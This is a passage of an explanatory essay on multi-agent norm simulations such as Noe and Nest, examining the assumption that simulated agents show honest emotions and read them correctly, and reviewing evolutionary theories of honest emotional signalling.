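# Can artificial agents be assumed to show honest emotions and to read each other's emotions correctly?

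## What is assumed when simulated agents show emotions?

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model of a group of agents, programs that each observe their surroundings, pursue goals and choose actions. Researchers run it to see what patterns arise when the agents interact. One such pattern is the social norm, a shared expectation about behaviour that members of a group enforce on each other. In some simulations, agents enforce norms with emotions, responding with anger when another agent breaks a norm and with approval when it keeps one. The designers have to decide how the emotion inside one agent relates to the emotion that a second agent believes it has, and the simplest choice is to make the two identical.

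*Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) explains a simulation in which agents show emotions, using the example of a queue outside a grocery store. Alice is waiting in line when Bob arrives, walks past her and takes a place near the door. Alice is angry and scowls at him. Bob notices the scowl, understands that she is angry because he pushed in, and goes to the back the next time. Each norm in the simulation is a relation with four parts: Caleb, the store manager (the object of the norm), prohibits Bob (its subject) from jumping ahead (the consequent) when people are lining up at the store (the antecedent).

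This norm need not be written down. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of norms among agents that run on language models, describes social norms as unwritten rules that groups enforce without a central authority, largely through approval, reputation and the choice of whom to deal with. *Normative Emotional Agents*, a survey by Argente, Del Val and colleagues of agent designs that combine norms with emotions, illustrates the difference between such norms and law with a taxi rank. Under the licensing rules it cites, a driver further back may accept a passenger once he has told the passenger to try the first cab. Other drivers still frown on it, and only their disapproval marks the act as wrong.

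Such a reaction is a sanction, a reward or punishment for keeping or breaking a norm. In Noe, negative sanctions include scolding and simply expressing disdain, annoyance or disgust, so Alice's scowl counts as a punishment. *Engineering Normative and Cognitive Agents with Emotions and Values* (Tzeng, 2022) distinguishes expressed emotions that work as sanctions from those that work as information, from which an observer can infer mental states it cannot see. Bob may dislike the scowl and also learn from it that people in this queue care about their places.

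### From the event to the emotion

The program produces Alice's anger through appraisal, which evaluates an event against an agent's goals and norms and outputs an emotion. Most of the designs that Argente and colleagues review take their appraisal rules from the OCC model, named after Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, who set it out in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988).

The OCC model sorts 22 emotions by what they are about. Joy and pity concern the consequences of events, pride and admiration concern the actions of agents, and love and hate concern objects. Anger belongs to a compound group because it concerns both another agent's action and its consequences. A customer behind Bob's new place in the queue who disapproves of what he did and loses time feels anger. A customer ahead of him who disapproves but loses no time feels only reproach, the OCC emotion for disapproving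 of someone else's action.

How strong the emotion is depends on a short calculation, which Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, in *A Formal Model of Emotions*, lay out. Each emotion has its own list of variables. For gratitude, the opposite of anger, they are how praiseworthy the action was, how unexpected the event was and how desirable it was. A weighted sum of the variables gives the emotion's potential, and then

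intensity = max(0, potential − threshold).

The threshold varies with mood. A good mood raises the thresholds of negative emotions, so on a good day Alice may watch Bob push in and feel nothing. Steunebrink and colleagues also say the model suits artificial agents because its objects, actions and events correspond to the other agents, plans and accomplished goals that agent programs already represent.

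Alice's anger is an other-directed emotion, since it concerns another agent's act, while any guilt Bob feels about pushing in is self-directed, since it concerns his own. Social ties can change which kind of emotion an act produces. In *Blame on Them, Shame on Us*, Ferreira, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2013) propose a model in which an agent feels reproach when a stranger breaches a norm, but shame when the agent itself or someone it likes does so. If Bob were Alice's brother, she might be embarrassed rather than angry.

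Bob cannot work out Alice's emotion from his own act alone, because her emotion also depends on her mood, her place in the line and her relationship to him. So he has to go by what she shows.

### The chain and its two equalities

The episode in the queue has five steps:

event → felt emotion → display → perceived emotion → response

Bob's pushing in is the event. The felt emotion is the value that Alice's appraisal process computes, and calling it "felt" implies nothing about conscious experience. Her scowl is the display. In other settings, the display might be a tone of voice, a line of text or a number that the program broadcasts to every agent nearby. The perceived emotion is the one Bob, after seeing the display, believes Alice has. His response is what he then does, such as joining the end of the line next time.

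Tzeng and colleagues fix the middle of this chain in a single sentence of *Noe*. They assume that their "agents express true and honest emotions and can correctly perceive the expressed emotions". They then put it in other words: "felt emotions are equal to expressed emotions". The paraphrase is narrower than the sentence it explains. It covers the step from felt emotion to display and leaves out the step from display to perceived emotion. The full sentence contains two separate assumptions:

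- the honest-display assumption: display = felt emotion;
- the accurate-perception assumption: perceived emotion = display.

If agents show their emotions honestly and read each other's correctly, the perceived emotion equals the felt emotion, so Bob has the same information about Alice's emotional state as her own program. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Suppose emotions are signed numbers, as in Noe, where negative values represent unpleasant emotions and larger magnitudes represent stronger ones. Suppose also that Bob's act gives Alice a felt emotion of −2, unless she does not mind it.

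| What happens | Felt | Display | Perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Alice hides her anger | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice exaggerates her anger | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Alice does not mind and fakes anger | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Bob takes the scowl for a neutral face | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Alice exaggerates and Bob discounts by half | −2 | −4 | −2 |

In the last case, Bob's belief is correct even though neither assumption holds, so a correct belief is not enough to show that the assumptions were met. Alice's display is not honest, and Bob does not take it at face value. He knows that she is dramatic, corrects for it, and ends up believing exactly what she feels.

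### How the equalities fail

Hiding, exaggerating and faking emotions each break the honest-display assumption in a different way. An agent that hides an emotion withholds information, leaving Bob to think that nobody objected. An agent that exaggerates shows an emotion it feels, but more strongly than it feels it. An agent that fakes shows an emotion it doesn't feel, as when Alice scowls only because the people behind her expect somebody to. An agent can also do more than one of these at once. For example, if Alice is furious but smiles at Bob, she hides anger and fakes approval.

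In the design that Argente and colleagues propose, appraisal leads to an emotion, and a further process called coping then determines whether and how the agent reacts, for instance with a facial expression, a gesture or a change in its speech. Coping depends on the agent's personality, so two agents that feel the same emotion could show different things. Noe builds on this architecture, but Tzeng and colleagues list only appraisal and emotion generation in its emotional component. Noe has no separate process to decide what to show, so its display repeats the felt value.

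Bob can misread Alice even when she shows her emotions honestly. The simplest error is to mistake the emotion itself, for example by taking an angry scowl for tiredness or a squint against the sun. A single number per emotion, as in the table, can represent this error but not errors about the emotion's target or cause, which may matter as much for learning a norm.

An agent can be wrong about whom an emotion is directed at. Alice may be glaring past Bob at a cashier who has stopped to chat, while Bob believes the glare is for him. Such a mistake can punish an innocent agent or let a guilty one think that someone else is being blamed. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) mentions a similar case, in which Becka, who is out in public with symptoms of COVID-19, may be mistaken in thinking that David's coldness concerns her. In the paper's simulation, however, agents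 can misjudge one another's health but never one another's messages.

An error about the cause is subtler, because Bob gets both the emotion and its target right. Tzeng and colleagues give Alice and Bob a commitment to keep their distance during a pandemic, in addition to the norm against queue-jumping. Bob sees that Alice is angry with him and concludes that he stood too close. Next time he leaves a generous gap but jumps the queue again, because he has learned the wrong norm from a sanction that reached him at full strength.

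Honest display and accurate perception guarantee that one agent's emotion is conveyed correctly to another, but not that the appraisal behind it is sound. For example, a friend may have been keeping Bob's place without Alice knowing. Her anger is then real, her scowl shows it faithfully, and Bob reads it correctly, but the anger is unfounded.

### Which links between norms and emotions need displays

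Some uses of emotion in a norm-governed group don't depend on what agents show each other. Argente and colleagues distinguish four relations between norms and emotions, using the taxi rank as their example throughout.

1. Emotions enter an agent's reasoning about whether to follow a norm. A driver who considers taking a passenger out of turn weighs his present emotional state and the emotions he expects to follow, in himself and in his colleagues.
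2. Keeping or breaking a norm generates emotions, both in the agent that acts and in those who watch.
3. Emotions enforce social norms.
4. Emotions help agents to internalise norms, so that a rule of the group becomes a private norm, a principle the agent holds for itself.

The second relation needs no displays of emotion. The colleagues must see the driver jump the rank to get angry, but nobody has to see their faces. The first relation needs displays only indirectly. The driver can check his own mood without looking at anyone, but unless a programmer supplied his forecast of his colleagues' anger, its obvious source is past displays. If those were fake or he misread them, the forecast is wrong.

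Emotions can enforce norms in two ways. Argente and colleagues point out that a violator can feel shame or guilt even if no one noticed the violation. This process is internal, so it depends on neither of the two assumptions. Other agents can also respond with contempt or anger, but these emotions affect the violator only if someone shows them and the violator reads them. The two processes can also combine. In Noe, receiving negative emotions from others triggers shame or guilt in an agent, so even self-directed emotions can depend on another agent's display.

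Internalisation similarly depends on displayed emotions in some cases but not in others. A driver's own repeated discomfort may be enough to turn a custom into a principle, and guilt can sustain a norm he already knows. But a novice who has never heard of the custom has nothing to feel guilty about, so guilt alone cannot teach it to him. Argente and colleagues describe a novice who picks up a passenger without being first in line, sees his colleagues' negative emotions, and infers that the act is not acceptable. This case depends on displays more than any other in their survey, since the novice has no independent knowledge of the norm against which to check what he sees. He also has to identify correctly what caused those emotions.

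The honesty of emotional displays was less of a concern in earlier models. Argente and colleagues compare eight designs. Four use emotions in reasoning about norms, five generate emotions when an agent keeps or breaks a norm, and only one, by von Scheve and others, fully uses emotions to enforce social norms. None uses them to internalise private norms. In most of the designs, a programmer wrote the norms into the agents beforehand, so agents did not have to learn them from each other's expressions. Honesty becomes a serious question once designers use emotional displays to punish and to teach.

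### Why modellers simplify here

Simulated agents are assumed to show honest emotions partly to keep the model tractable. Tzeng and colleagues say that they used a single norm and a simplified form of emotional expression in Noe to keep the problem manageable. Under the honest-display assumption, an agent chooses only its action at each step, and its display follows automatically. Without the assumption, it must also choose what to show, so it needs some reason to prefer one display to another. Every observer must then estimate what lies behind each display. That estimate depends on how often agents fake, and how often faking benefits them depends on what observers believe, so a model of queueing would also have to model strategic communication.

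The modellers also want to isolate one mechanism. Noe is meant to test whether emotional responses affect the emergence of norms. If its agents could also lie about their emotions and misread each other's, a norm might fail to take hold because the emotions were too weak, because the agents faked them or because nobody understood them. Assuming that agents show emotions honestly and read them correctly lets the designers rule out the last two explanations. This is ordinary experimental practice, and it is sound as long as the conclusion states the same assumption. The result is not necessarily a best case for emotional enforcement, because some errors may help a norm. If Bob overestimates Alice's anger, he may behave better than if he reads it exactly.

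In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge a threat to their study's validity: people observe one another imperfectly and may deceive or withhold information. To address this, they assume that agents can infer each other's communications and that all communication is genuine and honest. This assumption protects comparisons between simulated societies, but it doesn't help establish that the results apply to people, who may still misread or deceive each other.

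At the end of their earlier paper, *Noe*, Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this assumption. They write that recognising emotions is difficult and that an emotion can also be "a tool to influence, persuade, or deceive others". They call it crucial to model such cases when humans are involved.

In a program like Noe, the honest-display assumption is at least true of the simulated world, because the designers made it true. It is not guaranteed in simulations whose agents run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give each agent a lasting emotional state on three scales (pleasure, arousal and dominance), but a language model still has to turn that state into words, and the words may not match it. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026) compares simulated agents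 with a large set of reactions from Facebook users and reports that the agents express less anger than people do. A comparison of expressed emotions like this one cannot show whether the agents had little anger or expressed less than they had.

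## What have norm simulations found while taking honest displays for granted?

In Noe, Tzeng and colleagues openly assume that displays are honest, then measure how well a norm fares under that assumption. Their agents live in homes and share a grocery store that serves eight customers per time step. An agent's health runs from 0 to 100 and falls by one point per step. The agent looks for food when its health drops below 80% and dies when it reaches zero. Food expires after 15 steps, so agents must keep returning to the store. When the store is full, a hungry agent can wait in the line outside or jump ahead.

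### How a Noe agent decides

At each step, every agent goes through the same loop:

1. It observes its surroundings, including the emotions that other agents in the same place display.
2. It settles on what it wants most, which is either to get food or to wander.
3. It chooses an action.
4. It checks whether the action kept or broke the queueing norm and directs an emotion at itself, such as guilt.
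5. It sees what the other agents did and directs emotions at them, negative ones at queue-jumpers and positive ones at those who wait.

Other agents observe these fifth-step emotions in the first step of the next round. Each emotion lasts two steps and loses one unit of intensity per step, but several can add up. Bob is under more pressure if five customers scowl at him than if only Alice does, but three steps later nobody is still angry with him.

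Displayed emotions enter the decision in the third step. When an action brings a norm into play, the program computes

score(action) = result(action) × amplifier(emotions nearby)

and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The result includes some fixed payoffs. Dying costs 500 points, keeping the norm earns 1 point and breaking it costs 1.

Tzeng and colleagues give no formula for the amplifier, but they write that agents surrounded by negative emotions may overestimate bad outcomes, so it presumably enlarges losses more than gains. If it multiplied every option's score by the same positive number, it would never change the choice between waiting and jumping the queue. Suppose jumping saves Bob time worth 3 points but loses him 1 point for breaking the norm, while waiting is worth 1. In a calm queue he jumps, because 3 − 1 = 2 is more than 1. If angry faces triple the loss, jumping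 is worth 3 − 3 = 0, and he waits.

In the pseudo-code, the amplifier takes in all the emotions displayed nearby, whoever their target is. Bob can therefore become more cautious when Alice scowls at somebody else.

### What happened in the queue

Tzeng and colleagues compared four societies of 400 agents each, ran each for 3,000 steps and averaged the results over ten runs. Agents in the obedient society always queue. Agents in the anarchy society jump the line whenever they can't get food. In the sanctioning society, agents reward and punish each other directly, without emotions, and decide based on their past experience of keeping or breaking the norm. Noe agents consider past experience, their own emotions, the emotions of those around them and the likely outcome of each choice.

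| Society | Share of cases in which agents kept the norm | Deaths | Average health | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | always | 55.3 | 79.27 | 8.95 |
| Anarchy | 0.22 | 81.6 | 79.50 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | 0.88 | 169.3 | 86.26 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 0.99 | 54.0 | 79.00 | 8.95 |

Noe agents kept the norm more often than sanctioning agents and learned to do so in about 100 steps, compared with 1,500 for sanctioning agents. The difference in norm-keeping between the two societies is more than 13 times the standard deviation between runs, so chance does not plausibly explain it.

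The sanctioning society looks better on health and waiting time only because so many of its members have died. About 231 of its 400 agents survive, compared with 346 in Noe, and they share a store that still serves eight customers per step. It loses twice as many agents as the anarchy society, which has no sanctions, so a half-established norm can be worse than none. Tzeng and colleagues explain that some sanctioning agents take advantage of those who learn the norm faster, pushing in while the quick learners wait their turn, and some of the quick learners starve in the queue.

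The obedient society, whose agents have no emotions, is a more instructive comparison. Its results are almost identical to Noe's, with about one more death and the same waiting time. So in this environment, a low death toll seems to come from everyone queueing early on, whatever their reason. If emotions saved lives in Noe, they did so by getting agents to comply quickly.

It is hard to say whether emotions caused the rise from 0.88 to 0.99, because Noe agents differ from sanctioning agents in two ways. They respond to emotions, and they also estimate the consequences of their choices, including a possible death, which scores −500 points. Tzeng and colleagues attribute the deaths in the sanctioning society to its agents' failure to consider severe consequences. To separate the two influences, they would have needed one society whose agents estimate consequences but ignore emotions, and another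 whose agents do the reverse.

### Honesty by construction

Noe agents cannot be dishonest because they have no process for deciding what to show. In the pseudo-code of an earlier draft, Tzeng and colleagues use a single variable, E, for both the emotion an observer has and the sanction it delivers. The experiment therefore never compares honest agents with dishonest ones, and cannot show whether, or how much, honesty matters.

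The agents also have little to be dishonest about. Agents in Noe appraise only whether the norm was kept, and every agent has the norm in its program from the start. When Alice scowls at Bob for jumping the queue, he already knows that he jumped it and that this is against the norm, so her scowl puts pressure on him but gives him no new information. No agent in this simulation is like the novice at the taxi rank, who has to work out an unfamiliar custom from his colleagues' faces. "Norm emergence" here means that agents come to follow a norm they all know.

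Anger is also rare once the norm has taken hold. With 99% compliance, there are few queue-jumpers to be angry with, and Tzeng and colleagues report that Noe agents stay in positive emotions during the simulation. For most of the 3,000 steps, then, the agents mainly show each other approval for standing in line. A modified version could still help researchers study dishonesty, but the current one provides more evidence about the threat of sincere anger than about anger that agents often have to show.

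### Emotions as punishment and as warning

In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng and colleagues extend both assumptions from emotions to every kind of message. They test their framework, Nest, in a simulated pandemic. A hundred agents, 30 of them infected at the start, move between their homes, a park, a cafe and a vaccination clinic, and a norm prohibits visibly ill agents from being in public places. Other agents can respond to a breach in four ways:

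- A sanction forces the ill agent into quarantine at home.
- A tell is an explicit message about what the agent did wrong and what punishment may follow.
- An emote is a displayed emotion, which works as a mild punishment and costs the receiver half as much as quarantine does.
- A hint is also a displayed attitude, but the receiver additionally treats it as a sign that it may end up in quarantine.

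Tzeng and colleagues compare five societies. Agents in Primitive do not communicate. In the other four, an agent has a 38% probability of receiving some communication, so none of these societies learns faster merely because its agents communicate more often. In Penalty, the full 38% is quarantine. Tell, Emote and Nest each have 20% quarantine and 18% of a softer response, which is tells in Tell, emotes in Emote and hints in Nest.

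The agents learn by Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation and adjusts it slightly after every step. Tells and hints enter through reward shaping, which adds an extra reward F to the ordinary reward r:

r′ = r + F, where F = γκΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

Here s and a are the current situation and action, and s′ and a′ are the next ones. Φ is the reward or punishment that messages have led the agent to expect. The discount factor γ, set at 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. κ is the probability that the expected punishment follows. Tzeng and colleagues set it at 0.5 for a tell and 0.3 for a hint.

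Suppose Becka is ill and hints have led her to expect a punishment of −1 in the cafe and nothing at home. When she leaves home for the cafe, the extra reward is 0.9 × 0.3 × (−1) − 0 = −0.27. After an explicit tell, it would be −0.45, so a vague expression of coldness deters her a little over half as much.

Under this formula, however, Becka gains more by leaving the cafe than she lost by entering it, because F = 0 − (−1) = +1 when she goes home again. In standard reward shaping, which has no κ, she would lose 0.9 on the way in, and the later gain of 1, discounted to 0.9, would cancel the loss exactly. Nest agents still learn to stay at home when they are ill, so either the program departs from the printed formula or the other rewards outweigh this one.

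Tzeng and colleagues trained the agents for 100,000 steps and averaged the results over 20 runs:

| | Primitive | Penalty | Emote | Tell | Nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (%) | 46.31 | 77.60 | 67.11 | 76.27 | 97.54 |
| Infected (%) | 13.29 | 2.65 | 3.78 | 2.96 | 0.22 |
| Deceased (%) | 41.01 | 19.75 | 29.10 | 20.78 | 2.08 |
| Vaccinated (%) | 82.41 | 36.72 | 32.69 | 35.33 | 93.57 |
| Share of infected agents who stay home | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
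| Goal satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Although agents in Emote showed their emotions honestly and read each other's correctly, they fared worse than agents in Penalty, with fewer healthy and more dead. Part of the reason may be that quarantine also removes an infectious agent from the cafe, which a scowl does not, and Emote replaces nearly half of Penalty's quarantines with displays. But Tell replaces the same share with tells and its agents fare almost as well as Penalty's, so the missing quarantines can't be the whole explanation. A tell, unlike an emote, also specifies which act was wrong and what may follow from it.

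Tzeng and colleagues count a norm as established when 90% of agents follow it, and the isolation norm passes that threshold in every society except Primitive, including Emote. By the end, infected agents stay home about equally often in Penalty, Emote and Tell, so many of Emote's extra deaths probably happened while its agents were still learning.

The contrast between Emote and Nest is more relevant to the accurate-perception assumption. Agents in both societies receive sincere expressions of disapproval at the same rate and recognise them correctly. Emote agents treat disapproval only as a small penalty, while Nest agents also treat it as evidence about what will happen to them. At the end, 98% of agents are healthy in Nest, compared with 67% in Emote. For a display to be useful, the receiver evidently has to draw the right conclusion from it as well as perceive the emotion correctly.

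It is unclear how much of the difference comes from that conclusion. The societies are balanced by the number of messages, but a hint carries a learning signal that an emote lacks. Nest agents also get vaccinated far more often, although the norm they enforce is about staying away from public places. Tzeng and colleagues say only that most Nest agents learn that vaccination maximises their payoff. Some of Nest's health advantage may therefore come from vaccination rather than from how agents interpret coldness.

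### Sincere anger at the wrong agent

Nest's agents do misjudge each other's health, because they react to how ill another agent looks. A healthy agent looks mildly ill 10% of the time and critically ill another 10% of the time, perhaps because it has pepper in its eyes. A mildly ill agent looks healthy 30% of the time, and a critically ill one 10% of the time.

So agents in Nest sometimes disapprove of a customer who has done nothing wrong and overlook one who has. They make these mistakes in appraisal, but their disapproval is sincere and other agents read it correctly. The isolation norm took hold despite these mistakes, which suggests that a norm can survive some unfounded disapproval. This is weaker evidence about faked disapproval, because Nest's mistakes are random, while an agent can choose when to fake disapproval and whom to target.

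Tzeng and colleagues also made the agents more alike than members of a real group would be by having them all share a single learned policy. They reasoned that bystanders learn from the reactions they witness. But because whatever one agent learns immediately applies to all of them, no agent can develop its own habit of exaggerating its emotions or of ignoring agents that exaggerate.

### Two runs with opposite results

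The published paper is inconsistent about how Emote performed. In the caption to a set of graphs, Tzeng and colleagues write that Emote had fewer infected and deceased agents and more healthy ones than the other baselines, despite a lower vaccination rate, but the figures in their table show the opposite. In the table's caption, they write that Emote did better than Penalty on three of eight measures and worse on five. By the printed figures, Emote did worse on seven and better only on the number of agents in forced quarantine, which it uses less by design.

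An earlier run of the same study may explain the confusion. The slides of a doctoral defence, *Human Centricity and Norm Awareness in Cognitive Systems* (Tzeng, 2023), describe a society that combined quarantine with displayed emotions and had no reward shaping, which matches the later description of Emote. In that society, 96.6% of agents were healthy and 3.0% had died, compared with 77.6% and 19.8% under quarantine alone. Only 11% of its agents were vaccinated. These numbers fit the stray caption well.

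Between the two runs, the results for quarantine alone hardly changed, but the share of healthy agents in the society with displayed emotions fell by almost 30 percentage points. The only visible change in that society's design was a rise in the rate of emotional displays from 12% to 18%, and it is not obvious why more disapproval of ill agents in cafes should make a society so much sicker. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, so it remains unclear whether displayed emotions do better or worse than quarantine, even when every display is honest and correctly read.

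### Data from human players

Unlike Noe and Nest, *The Interplay of Emotions and Norms in Multiagent Systems* (Kalia, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2019) contains data on people's emotions, though it leaves out displays. In the study, 30 computer science students played a variant of Colored Trails, a board game in which players need tiles of certain colours to reach a goal. Two players could chat and promise each other tiles, and each promise counted as a commitment, a type of norm that the player could keep or break. Each student played three games of five rounds against different opponents. At the start of each game and after every round, students recorded how they felt and how much they trusted their opponent.

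Kalia and colleagues used the answers to fit dynamic Bayesian networks, statistical models that here predict what happens in one round from the round before. They began with the links that earlier research suggested and kept those that significantly improved the fit. They removed the link from a player's emotion to whether that player kept promises in the next round because the data did not support it. But a player's emotion did help predict trust in the next round, and trust helped predict whether the player kept promises.

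If this pattern holds more generally, emotions affect norm-keeping mostly through trust. In Noe, they have a more direct role, since the emotions around an agent immediately change the scores of its options. The evidence from the game is thin, though, because it includes 119 kept promises and only 16 broken ones, which gave the model few violations to learn from.

The study also leaves out the step that the two assumptions concern, in which one player shows an emotion and another reads it. The emotions in the model are players' own answers to a survey, which their opponents never saw. Players could express emotions in the chat, but the model does not measure emotion from those expressions, and the researchers kept opponents anonymous and separated so that they could not exchange looks or tones of voice. The results concern how a player's feelings relate to that player's own trust and promises.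 They leave open whether an opponent would have shown the same feelings, or whether the player would have recognised them.

### Emotional norms before Noe

Earlier work shows that emotions can do a lot in a simulation even when no agent displays them. *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms* (Staller and Petta, 2001) started from an influential 1995 study by Conte and Castelfranchi, in which 50 agents look for 25 items of food on a grid and can attack each other while eating. The 1995 study compared agents that attacked blindly, agents that attacked only those no stronger than themselves, and agents that followed a "finder-keeper" norm and left alone any agent eating its own food. The norm limited attacks the most, led to the highest average strength and kept inequality low.

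In the original study, an agent that followed the norm did so without exception. Staller and Petta wanted agents that could keep a norm on one occasion and break it on another, so they made compliance depend on appraisal. An agent becomes hungrier as its strength falls, and the hungrier it is, the stronger its impulse to attack an agent that is eating. If the attack would break the norm, the program subtracts the strength of the agent's concern for the norm:

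utility of attacking = hunger − concern for the norm.

If the result is negative, the agent rules out the attack. Otherwise, the attack remains an option at the reduced value. For example, with a concern of 20, an agent whose hunger is 15 does not attack the finder, while one whose hunger is 30 may attack.

Staller and Petta report that they reproduced the original results and that their agents also performed consistently when obeying the norm only under certain conditions. Agents in their program do not react to attacks on others, so bystanders never show disapproval of an aggressor. An agent's own appraisal of the breach it is about to commit restrains it, so self-directed emotions alone can sustain at least this norm.

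The two researchers describe how people tone down their expressions or replace them with others, and they mention the question of how reliably faces and voices reveal a person's emotional dispositions. But they modelled only the control of impulses and put deception outside the scope of their paper.

*My agents love to conform* (von Scheve, Moldt and colleagues, 2006) gave displays a much larger role. As Tzeng and colleagues summarise the model, an agent that sees another break a norm responds with a strong negative emotion, such as contempt or disgust, which serves as the punishment. It causes shame or guilt in the violator, and fear of such reactions leads others to conform. The account as it stands requires agents both to display emotions honestly and to read them correctly, because the violator's shame is supposed to respond to contempt the observer actually feels.

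The article is mostly theoretical. Von Scheve and colleagues examine how emotions maintain norms in human and artificial societies, and outline how to apply the idea in SONAR, a multi-agent architecture that draws on sociology. They also argue that unintentional behaviour can serve a norm. This suggests one reason to expect honesty, because an agent that grimaces without deciding to is not choosing a false display. A companion paper, *Emotion-based norm enforcement and maintenance in multi-agent systems* (Fix, von Scheve and Moldt, 2006), proposes to model the same process with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from one state to another according to fixed rules.

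### After Nest

As of October 2026, no successor to Noe or Nest from the past two years appears to drop either part of the assumption that agents show honest emotions and read each other's emotions correctly. The future work that Tzeng and colleagues propose in the two papers is mostly about distinguishing between specific emotions, mixing agents with different personalities and adding human values. They called for models of deceptive emotions in Noe, but kept the assumption in Nest three years later.

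In this line of research, the closest thing to a strategic display involves reasons rather than emotions. In the same 2023 slides, Tzeng describes Exanna, a simulation in which agents decide whether to wear a mask and then justify the decision to others. When giving its reasons, an agent leaves out private details that are irrelevant to the values it wants to present. The observer considers whether it would have made the same decision given those reasons, and rewards or punishes the agent accordingly.

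Exanna agents gave away less private information and resolved more conflicts than agents that revealed everything or shared their full decision rules, but they departed from their own goals more often. Exanna agents can choose which reasons to withhold, but they cannot invent false ones.

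## Why would a self-interested agent show what it feels?

Agents in Noe show what they feel because the program gives them no choice. If Alice could choose her display, she would sometimes gain by faking it. A fake scowl might keep Bob out of the queue, and smiling when she is angry might spare her a quarrel. A self-interested Alice would then need a reason to be honest. Economists, biologists and philosophers have proposed several reasons, but each holds only under certain conditions.

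### Emotions as commitments

Suppose Bob gains 3 points by pushing into a queue. If Alice confronts him, he keeps his place, but he loses 4 points in the quarrel and she loses 1. A calm Alice won't confront him, because she would lose a point and gain nothing. Bob can work this out, so he pushes in. Now suppose Alice has a temper that makes her confront any queue-jumper, however much she loses by it. Bob would end up with 3 − 4 = −1 if he pushed in, so he waits, and Alice loses nothing.

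Her temper works as a strategic commitment, which means giving up some freedom of action in order to influence someone else. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. For example, a general who burns the bridges behind his army can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this may retreat instead. *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (Hirshleifer, 1987) applied this reasoning to emotions, and Robert Frank developed it in a paper the same year and in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises Frank's view that guilt holds people back from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and that anger drives them to punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by it.

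A commitment helps an agent only if others can see it. If Bob doesn't know about Alice's temper, he pushes in, she confronts him, and both end up worse off than if he had waited. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) gives the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but where people need partners they can trust, a reputation for blushing can be a great advantage. The signal also has to be hard to fake. If a calm agent could scowl as convincingly as an angry one and then back down, Bob would have no reason to take scowls seriously.

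Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment on whether anger makes threats believable. One player proposed how to split a dollar, and the other could accept the split or destroy the whole dollar. Before the offer, the second player, an actress working for the researchers, sent a written demand with a short video of her face. When she demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded half, her expression made no difference, presumably because proposers already believed that she would reject anything less.

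The pattern fits the commitment theory, since anger helped only where the words alone were hard to believe. However, the actress had trained to make the expression and sent a preset message. Proposers therefore paid more in response to a display with no real threat behind it, which would tempt a calm agent to fake anger. *Credible Threats* (2025), a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that communicated threats can have a large effect, through beliefs and emotions, where standard analysis predicts none.

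### Can honest displays survive mimics?

Once observers trust a display, an agent can gain by faking it. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) reviews a biological example of this problem, the green-beard effect. William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible feature, the ability to recognise that feature in others, and a tendency to help those who have it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the feature. The arrangement is fragile because a mutant "falsebeard" can grow the beard and receive help without giving any, so its descendants multiply at the helpers' expense.

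Frank's 1987 model is open to the same objection. Its agents play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Honest agents tend to show one kind of marker and dishonest agents another. Koliofotis points out that if a modeller adds cheats with the honest agents' marker, they invade and drive honesty to extinction. Frank left such agents out, and nothing in the model justifies the omission.

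Frank expects honest and dishonest types to coexist, because judging character takes effort. The following payoffs, chosen only for the example, illustrate how this could work. Two honest partners earn 2 points each, and two cheats earn 1 each. If only one partner cheats, the cheat earns 3 and the honest partner 0. An honest agent can give up 0.5 points to inspect possible partners closely and find another honest one, leaving it with 1.5. Without inspecting, it earns 2h on average, where h is the share of honest agents. Inspecting therefore leaves it better off only while h is below 75%.

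When fewer than 75% of agents are honest, honest agents inspect, cheats can pair only with each other, and honesty earns 1.5 against 1 for cheating. Above 75%, honest agents stop inspecting and cheats do better, so universal honesty can't last in this example. Both effects push the honest share back towards 75%. If inspection costs 0.8 instead, the share settles at 60%. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a teaching digest of Frank's paper, states the general rule that the share of defectors rises with the cost of detecting character.

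Cheats can coexist with honest agents even if nobody inspects anyone. Silvia Sonderegger and a colleague (2013) propose a model in which people expect others to be like themselves. Trustworthy people therefore expect more trustworthiness and trade more, and the extra trade can make up for what they lose by being honest.

Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, argue that the experimental evidence doesn't support Frank. People in their experiments predicted their partners' choices in the prisoner's dilemma better than chance, as his theory requires, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate when they expect their partner to. Frank repeats in his reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), that economists should credit people with unselfish tastes only if those tastes plausibly don't hamper them in competing for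 resources. By that standard, people have to avoid cheats often enough to cancel what the cheats gain, and reading each other somewhat better than chance isn't enough.

Koliofotis defends Frank against the mimics by separating the 1987 model from the later book. In the book, an emotion such as sympathy causes both the helpful behaviour and the visible marker:

cooperative behaviour ← emotion → display

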